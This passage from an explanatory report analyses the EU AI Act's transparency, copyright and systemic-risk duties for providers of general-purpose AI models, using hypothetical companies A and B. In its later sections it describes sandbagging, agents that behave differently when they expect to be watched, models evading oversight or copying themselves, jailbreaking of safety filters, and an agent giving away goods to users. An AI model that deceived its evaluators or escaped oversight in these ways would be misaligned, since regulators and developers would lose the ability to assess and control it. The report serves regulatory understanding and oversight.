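If A never measured its energy use, it can estimate it from compute. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the training run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, it would use about 2,500 megawatt-hours. This leaves out cooling and the rest of the data centre, which another provider might include, so two providers' figures may not be comparable. Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe a common method. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the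 Commission has consulted developers on how to measure energy use and may also introduce an energy and emissions label for AI.

The Code of Practice combines Annexes XI and XII in one questionnaire, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Providers that sign the Code may use it to record the required information. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to only about 3,000 words, including 400 on the training process and 200 on measures to detect bias. Boxes beside each item show who may see the answer. For A's model, the result would look like this:

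| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not included |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not included |
| Energy used for training | 2.5 × 10^3 MWh | 2.5 × 10^3 MWh | Not included |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Included | Included | Not included |
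| Types of data source | Included | Included | Included |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Included | Included | Included |

The Form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires them. Annex XI mentions them only among the extra items for models with systemic risk. A provider could therefore complete every field and still have to document its evaluation results for the AI Office.

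The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose and limit the request to what it strictly needs. Officials who receive the documents must keep trade secrets confidential.

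### Representatives for providers outside the EU

If A is an American company, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases the model there. The representative verifies that A has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after release, and answers requests from the AI Office. The AI Office can contact the representative in addition to A or instead of A. The representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think that A is breaching its duties.

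This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU who holds the documents, even if the engineers who wrote them are in California. Mätzler, who has experience representing such providers, concluded from the AI Office's first requests in August 2026 that the office expected providers to have appointed a representative by then (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

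### Information for companies that build on the model

Company B needs to understand A's model to build a working recruitment tool, and will need information from A to comply with the law. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives both reasons for the duty to inform downstream providers. From 2 December 2027, B must have its own technical documentation, manage the tool's risks, show that the tool is accurate enough and give employers instructions for using it.

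The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what A must provide at a minimum, and B can use several of the items directly:

- A's acceptable use policy might prohibit fully automated hiring decisions. B would then have to design the tool so that a recruiter decides, and explain this in its instructions.
- The maximum input size determines how many CVs the model can compare at once, and whether B has to split up a long one.
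- The description of the training data helps B plan its tests. If A trained mostly on web pages, the model may have absorbed common stereotypes about who does which job.
- The model's architecture, licence and software requirements can go into B's own documentation.

Annex XII doesn't list error rates or test results, so B has to test how the model ranks men and women with equivalent CVs. Under the Form, B also doesn't receive A's account of how it checked the data for bias, even though bias is one of the main risks of a recruitment tool. B has to look in A's public training summary to learn which languages the data covers.

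Without the compute figure, B also can't use the one-third test to check whether it has become a provider by fine-tuning the model, unless it can estimate A's compute in some other way. If it can't, the much lower fixed threshold applies.

B can ask A for more information. Article 53(1)(b) requires A to provide information that gives downstream providers a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. Signatories of the Code must answer requests for such information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. But A may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and B can't easily judge whether a refusal is justified. Once the tool counts as high-risk, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, which gives B another way to get what it needs.

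### The copyright policy

Developers copy texts, images and other works to train a model, and copying normally requires the rights holder's permission. Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, the EU's copyright directive, makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content. The exception applies if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rights holder hasn't opted out. For content publicly available online, an opt-out can be machine-readable, such as an instruction in a website's code.

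A developer needs permission to mine a work whose owner has opted out, as the Commission confirmed in a reply published by the European Parliament (2026) in July. The Commission added that the Court of Justice still had to rule in case C-250/25 on how to interpret the mining exception.

Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) points out that this applies to any model offered in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it by training elsewhere. But copyright is territorial. If a provider ignored a French publisher's opt-out while copying its articles in the United States, the AI Office might find that the provider had breached the AI Act, while a French court might find no copyright infringement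 in France.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (2025) turns the duty into specific commitments. Signatories put their copyright policy in one document and make someone responsible for it. They don't bypass paywalls, and they exclude websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates. They take proportionate technical measures to stop the model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and they name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints. They don't have to publish the policy, but the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

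To respect opt-outs, signatories must follow robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of the site to avoid. This works well for a publisher that controls its own website. But a photographer can't edit the file of a newspaper site that shows her pictures, and a novelist can't edit the file of a site where someone else has uploaded his book. A marker inside the image or text file would solve this because it travels with the work. Signatories have to respect such markers only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed.

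The Commission, with help from the EU's intellectual property office, has launched a process to agree on opt-out methods that meet these conditions, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CEPIC's summary of the consultation, *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, explains that the Commission wants a list of methods that developers should respect when they crawl the web. Lawyers disagree about what "machine-readable" means. A language model can read a sentence in a website's terms of use, but a simple crawler can't act on it. González Otero argues in *AI and copyright* that this practical problem has become urgent again since the German ruling on LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes large image datasets for AI training.

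The Code also has a gap for data that other organisations have collected. An earlier draft would have required signatories to try to find out whether the crawlers behind such data had respected robots.txt. The final version dropped this requirement, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*. Copyright law still applies to the data, as the Code states, but signatories don't have to check the data to comply with the Code.

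In March 2025, major rights holders said the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" (Fortune, 2025). In early 2026, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee described opt-outs as often impractical and called for new rules on licensing, according to Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright*.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system, arguing that requiring a licence for every work would hold back AI development, whereas opt-outs leave creators with some control. Copyright also still protects them against infringing output. This helps a novelist if a model reproduces a chapter, but not if it produces cheap, original novels in the same genre. For that novelist, control over training is the more valuable right, and it depends on an opt-out that developers can detect.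 Biga accepts that the system needs standardised, machine-readable opt-outs to be effective.

### The public summary of training content

Unlike the Code, the AI Office's template for the training summary is mandatory. A provider must publish its summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model. If the provider continues to train the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

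The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. The amount of detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of the public data of one type, such as text; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
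| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which types of content | Names of the licensors |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; a general description of the others | Names that aren't publicly known |
| The provider's own web crawling | Crawler names, dates, types of website and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains, and individual pages and works |
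| Users' data | Whether it used such data, and from which services | The amount of data |
| Synthetic data | Models used to generate it | The amount of data |

The provider must also explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It gives the total size of the data only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another. A's 15 trillion tokens fall into the top range, which has no upper limit.

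The list of domains is the most useful part for many rights holders. If A's crawler gathered training data from 2 million domains, A would have to list the 10% that supplied the most content, or 200,000 domains. A small or medium-sized company lists only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper would probably find its site on A's list, but an illustrator with a small website might not. The scope of the 10% rule confused companies at first, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

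The list covers only pages that A crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. If A took all its web data from Common Crawl, it would have to name the archive but wouldn't have to list any domains. A rights holder could search the archive for its own pages if A specified which edition it used.

### Trade secrets and the level of detail

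Rights holders complain that this kind of summary doesn't show whether a developer used a particular work. A journalist might find a newspaper's domain on the list but still not know which articles the developer copied. The AI Office checks whether the summary is complete but doesn't examine individual works. EU law lets courts order disclosure in infringement proceedings, but a rights holder first needs enough evidence to bring a case.

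Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for a related reason. The think tank had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. The AI Office adopted Open Future's categories of data sources but replaced the figures with broad ranges.

Developers regard their training data as a trade secret. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Because many companies use similar training methods, the choice and mix of data can give one an advantage. A rival could copy a published mix without paying for the experiments behind it. To address this concern, Recital 107 says the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so the Commission left out the exact mix of sources.

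The trade-secret argument is strong for the proportions of sources and how they were filtered, but weaker for the names of websites that A crawled. Those pages are public, and site owners can often recognise a crawler in their server records. A complete list would still reveal something about A's choices, but A could answer questions about individual domains instead. The Commission recommends that providers do this voluntarily for domains missing from the summary. If it were compulsory, the illustrator could learn whether A had used the website, and A's competitors would learn very little. A's answer still wouldn't identify individual works, or copies of them on other people's websites.

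More detail doesn't always make a disclosure more useful. An illustrator, for example, can do more with a yes or no on whether one website was in the training data than with an exact token count. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on effective disclosure.

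### What providers have published so far

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but late that year Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described the model's data sources only in general terms.

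For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries until January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 without the official title. They assessed all five against 242 criteria, gave full, half or no marks for each, and weighted important criteria more heavily. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measured whether readers could find and understand it.

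| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, so rights holders may not have learned much from a summary with a high score. Bria scored well partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the second assessor checked the first one's marks instead of scoring independently. Phi-4's low score isn't evidence of a breach, because Microsoft first released the model in December 2024 and has until August 2027 to publish a summary. Still, the results show that small developers could complete the template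 while much richer companies had published nothing. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

In March 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any training data summaries. By early August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, all three had published at least one, as had Anthropic and Mistral. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries and graded 38. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. They were lower than January's mainly because the sample had changed, as many more providers had now published.

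The Lab, at Trinity College Dublin, found that none of the summaries listed the domains crawled. Only providers that crawled the web themselves, rather than relying entirely on public archives, need to include this list, so the omission looks like a clear breach by any that did. Most providers named Common Crawl without specifying the edition, which prevented rights holders from searching the right archive. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, although website owners need the name to block a particular crawler through robots.txt. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention any measures to remove child sexual abuse material.

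The Lab also counted 20 models without a summary, but some of these may not need their own. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both come from the same base model and their summaries would be identical, a single summary that names both models is enough. Among Chinese developers, the Lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

Later that month, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with it, according to Mondaq. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. That report appeared on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the requests must be wrong, and Mätzler's date of 24 August is more plausible. These figures don't give an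 overall compliance rate, because the Lab counted summaries and models while the AI Office counted companies.

Outsiders can't check the technical documentation, since it goes only to the authorities, and companies usually publish little voluntarily. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), eight companies scored zero on all five indicators for training data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute and energy used for their final training run. *MÖVE* (2026), a later comparison of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories of the Code documented their models only slightly better than other companies. They did better mainly on information for downstream users, such as licences and intended uses, and hardly any better on training data, copyright, bias, compute or energy. The Act doesn't require much of this information to be made public, so companies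 may have fuller records that only the AI Office can request.

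## How providers of the most capable models must assess and limit risk

Article 53 requires a provider to describe its model. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to find out how dangerous the model is and reduce the danger. Under Article 55(1)(a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. Under Article 55(1)(b), the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use.

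Neither duty specifies which risks to test for or when a provider must hold a model back. Providers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter names the main risks and sets out a procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but leaves signatories to define how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

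Suppose company A has signed the Code and is planning a 405-billion-parameter model that exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. The company must therefore go through the whole procedure.

### The written framework

A must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage systemic risk across all its models. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the new model, and at least two weeks before release. A must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, so it has at most six weeks from then to finalise the framework. The training run would take about eight weeks on 16,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, running at half their peak speed. A would therefore have to set its rules before it knew how capable the finished model was.

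The framework must include:

- the levels of risk, called tiers, that A will use to judge its models, and the safeguards it would need at each tier
- the points during development at which A will run quick tests
- a forecast of when A will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- the people responsible for managing risk
- any role that governments or other outsiders have in A's decision to proceed

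Providers can automate the quick tests. They might run them each time they have used another quarter of the planned compute, or before they give more employees access to the model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes these "trigger points" as legal compute thresholds, but each company chooses its own.

The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for this work. A provider can do this partly by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and having an executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitor it. That executive has less reason to play down a problem that would delay a launch.

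The provider gives the AI Office the full framework within five business days of its approval. The provider must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if there is reason to think that it no longer works or isn't being followed. The review must list any cases in which the provider broke its own rules and explain why.

### The four risks every signatory must examine

Before release, the provider must carry out a full risk assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. Every signatory to the European Commission's Code must examine four specified risks, whatever its model is for.

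| Risk | Definition in the Code | A question A might investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier to develop or more harmful | Could someone without specialist training get further towards a weapon with the model than without it? |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Does the model try to avoid oversight or copy itself to another computer? |
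| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Can the model find a flaw in a network and exploit it without human help? |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Can the model change voters' opinions through long, personalised conversations? |

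CBRN and cyber risks depend largely on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger, but one that corrects a novice's mistakes in the laboratory could add a lot. Loss of control, by contrast, can arise without a malicious user, when a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended or when the model creates or improves other AI models by itself.

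The definition of harmful manipulation is fairly narrow. It could cover a campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that uses the same model to persuade one customer to buy an overpriced phone contract.

A must then write scenarios for each risk, describing how the harm could occur. For cyber offence, one scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to attack hospitals. The scenarios determine which tests A needs.

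### How other risks enter the process

A must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. It starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. A must draw on these to compile a list of risks, then decide which are systemic and stem from its model.

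Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. The Code lists other features that point towards systemic risk, such as harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse.

Suppose company A finds that its model ranks women's CVs below equivalent ones from men. The bias could spread widely, because company B and many others use the model to assess applicants. But if much older models have the same bias, it may not be "specific" to the most advanced ones.

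*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) concludes that a risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models to count as "specific" to them. Requiring that a kind of harm be entirely absent from older models would exclude almost everything, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper's reading still covers a model that gives attackers much more help than its predecessors, but not discrimination that is equally bad in old and new models, however many people it affects.

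The requirement of an impact on the EU market is another obstacle, because discrimination violates people's rights even if its effect on trade is hard to measure. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" broadly, as something EU law has built partly on fundamental rights, but they acknowledge that the wording doesn't settle the matter.

They call the absence of fundamental rights from the four named risks a significant gap, and doubt that providers will give much attention to risks covered only by the general list. There is a practical case for giving the four priority, because B can test its own recruitment tool for bias but can't be expected to find out whether A's model helps people make weapons. Even so, A is still best placed to detect biases that its training data introduced into every product built on the model.

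Provider A must describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified the risks, so the AI Office can ask why A left out discrimination. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers some of the same risks. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights. When such a platform incorporates an AI model, recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that its risk management under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the platform assesses how the model and the platform affect each other. For example, a recommendation algorithm could show millions of people a false answer that a chatbot gave to one user.

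### Testing the model

For each risk, the provider gathers general information, such as research papers, records of past incidents and results from similar models, and then evaluates its own model. The European Commission's Code allows many methods, including sets of questions, practical tasks, simulations and attempts by experts to break the safeguards. The provider can also run a "human uplift study", which compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions can reveal only the problems its designers thought of.

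A test result is useful only if the testers drew out the model's full capabilities. A model might fail a hacking task because its safety training makes it refuse, because the testers gave it no tools, or because it ran out of time. An attacker might solve all three problems. The Code therefore requires signatories to match the effort and skill of the attackers in their scenarios, and to test the model with the tools it is likely to have in real products. Where appropriate, the testers must have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

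Providers must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research in which AI agents followed instructions when they expected monitoring but behaved differently at other times. A model's written reasoning may reveal such behaviour, but the paper also cites evidence that this text doesn't always reflect what drives the model's answers.

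The Code treats 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also requires enough staff and computing power to repeat tests and correct errors. Signatories must make the tests reproducible and show how far the results apply outside the test environment.

The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each kind of harm. The estimate may be a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, since nobody has reliable statistics on AI-assisted biological attacks, but it means that two companies could both write "moderate" and mean very different things.

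### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

A compares the results with the tiers in its framework. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do. A must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so that it has a next level of danger to watch for as its models improve. A must use tiers for the four named risks, but it may use different criteria for other risks if tiers aren't suitable.

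Suppose A tests models on a set of simulated company networks and places a model in its second cyber tier if the model can break into half of them without help. The European Commission's Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users may later find better ways to apply it. A sets the margin at 15 percentage points, so it treats any score of 35% or more as reaching the tier. The new model scores 38%, which places it in the second tier. Without the margin, A could have concluded that the model was still in the first.

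Reaching a tier doesn't automatically stop the release. A's framework specifies the safeguards that a model in the second tier needs, and A must decide whether the risk that remains with those safeguards in place is acceptable. It must decide this for each risk separately and for all the risks together.

If the answer is no, or A can foresee that it soon will be, A must act before going any further. It must hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if already released, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. The commitment covers development and use as well as release, so A can't keep an unacceptably dangerous model for its own engineers while it looks for a solution.

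### Safeguards

The Code lets A choose its safeguards. A could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give access only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The safeguards must be appropriate to the risk and able to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and fine-tuning, which can remove that training.

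In the example, A adds a filter that blocks help with hacking. Experts who try to get past the filter can then use the model to break into only 6% of the simulated networks. A might reasonably accept the remaining risk if it offers the model only through its API, where it controls the filter.

The same safeguard wouldn't work if A published the model's parameters, because anyone could then run the model without the filter and recover the original 38%. For this reason, the European Commission's Code requires signatories to take their release strategy into account. A could start with the API, watch how people use the model and decide later whether to publish the parameters. It can shut down an API if problems appear, but it can't recall parameters that people have downloaded.

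### The model report

A must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report contains:

- a description of the model, how it behaves and how A expects people to use it
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- the safeguards and their limitations
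- the reasons why A considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The random examples let the AI Office see what the scores are based on. If a provider reported that its model had failed 62% of the hacking tasks, the examples might show that the model had refused to attempt many of them. The AI Office can then ask for more.

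A provider must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and report discoveries that could change the risks from AI more generally. These include a much more efficient training method and signs that a model's written reasoning is becoming harder for people to follow.

The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. The provider may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider immediately submits an interim report. This must include the reasons for proceeding and any findings of wider importance, but it may leave out the detailed test results.

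The Code therefore doesn't create a licensing system, and A doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch its model. The AI Office might receive the report on launch day, or the full results three weeks after launch. It can still act against A later, but that may be too late if the model's parameters can be downloaded.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive information.

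### Independent evaluators

A's employees have an interest in a successful launch, so the Code also requires tests by independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on A and must be free to reach their own conclusions. An evaluator that earned most of its income from A would probably not qualify as independent, although the Code sets no limit on fees.

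Evaluators need expertise in the risk being assessed and in testing models, and they must keep confidential information secure. The provider must give them adequate time, information, computing power and access to the model, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, because it could use them to train the model to pass the same tests next time.

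Under one of the two exceptions in the European Commission's Code, a provider may do without external evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The provider must also justify the lack of an external evaluation in its report, so the AI Office will want to know why the search failed.

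The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, A might later release a smaller version of its new model. A doesn't need another external evaluation for that risk if the smaller version scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no new risk scenarios and has no known features that would make it materially more dangerous.

The earlier model must normally have gone through the Code's full procedure, but models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison. A new model could therefore avoid external testing because it resembles one that no outsider tested. The condition on benchmark scores limits this risk, since the new model can't be much more capable than one already on the market in mid-2025. The exception also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's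 risks are unacceptable.

### Monitoring after release

Millions of users will try things that a test team didn't. A must therefore keep gathering information about the model, for example from user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and public forums where people discuss ways around its safeguards. Because A runs its own chatbot, it must also monitor the model there. It can see less of how the model is used in B's recruitment tool, and if it has published the parameters, it can't observe most uses.

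A provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the model's written reasoning, if available. They must also get access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't take legal action against evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. It can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Without these protections, an evaluator might keep quiet about a serious flaw for fear of being sued or losing access. A provider doesn't have to give this access for a particular risk if its model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk.

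A must reassess the risks and update its report if it has reason to think that the original justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a better testing method or a new tool that extends what the model can do. If A makes a change that significantly affects the risks, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, A must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, A will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk A has identified.

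### What public benchmarks can show

The procedure depends on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used public benchmarks could do this. The researchers reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, selected five benchmarks these companies used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contained 194,955 questions in total.

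The researchers matched each question with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then gave the same sample to three language models and chose the one that agreed most closely with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

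Most questions, 104,640, were labelled as testing the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact. The labels also covered 56,249 questions on discriminatory bias and 36,258 on unreliable performance. Only five questions tested a model's ability to act autonomously, and none tested whether it could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

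The researchers also grouped the labels under the Code's four named risks. The table compares each risk's total with the number of questions on the most closely related capabilities.

| Risk | Questions on the closest capabilities | All questions the study linked to the risk | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 642 | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 17 | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 31 | 1,595 | 0.8% |
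| Loss of control | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure of 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions on hallucination and bias. Many of those are ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and they don't measure whether a model can deceive voters. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, dealt directly with manipulation, persuasion or deception. The 88.2% also counts a question twice if it has two of the relevant labels.

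The low figures for the other risks depend partly on the choice of benchmarks. The study left out tests of programming and mathematics, and it didn't include SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although its survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Its list of 13 capabilities also omits one of the 14 in the final Code, the ability to cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests whose results are often confidential.

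The study therefore shows that a provider couldn't meet its duties by publishing high scores on these six benchmarks, and the Code wouldn't allow that anyway. It doesn't show that companies fail to test for dangerous capabilities. Article 55 also refers to standardised protocols, but if each company designs its own tests for the gravest risks, the AI Office can't easily compare their results.

### AI agents

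An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Assessing and limiting risk is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's mistake can lead to real-world actions before anyone reads the output.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's approach to testing suits agents fairly well. Signatories must test models with the tools they will have when deployed. A provider might give an agent a long task and watch whether it starts to pursue its goal in harmful ways as conditions change. The Code's list of risk sources also includes collusion between AI systems.

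Even careful testing can miss a lot. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but Claude's success in one office didn't predict how it would do in another with more inventive users.

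The Code is weaker on safeguards. A filter can block a request for a complete cyberattack more easily than a long series of requests that each look harmless. For example, someone could ask an agent to list a company's computers, check which software they run, look up known flaws and then test one of them, but a security engineer might make the same requests. The researchers find the Code much less helpful for guarding against this kind of misuse, or against an agent that gradually adopts harmful methods while pursuing a legitimate goal.

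They also criticise the Code for giving almost no guidance on ways to keep agents under control, such as emergency stops. Its list of possible safeguards mentions identification and incident monitoring for agents, but signatories don't have to adopt them. The cybersecurity part goes further and includes isolating models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere.

They also criticize external evaluations for taking place only at set intervals, which means the evaluations can miss misuse that develops slowly. This understates what the Code offers, because evaluators also have access after release. But evaluators study the model and usually can't see what a particular agent is doing inside a customer's company. A full assessment of B's recruitment agent requires both A's knowledge of the model and B's knowledge of which tools the agent has and what it does with them.

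### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A provider sets its own risk tiers, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this discretion leads to different interpretations and makes enforcement harder. Many of the Code's requirements depend on words such as "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Kyrychenko and colleagues similarly find detailed rules on how to structure risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out.

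A competitor of A's might set its second cyber tier at 80% of simulated networks instead of 50%. A model that scored 60% would then need stronger safeguards at A but not at the competitor. Both companies' tiers would be measurable, and each company would have at least one tier that the model hadn't reached.

The Code does limit this freedom. Companies must justify their tiers, and their frameworks must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If A raised its threshold from 50% to 80% shortly before a launch, it would have to record the change, explain it and send the updated framework to the AI Office. The AI Office could compare A's framework with its competitor's and ask the competitor why its tier was so high. The system's strictness therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has the expertise and the will to reject a poor justification.

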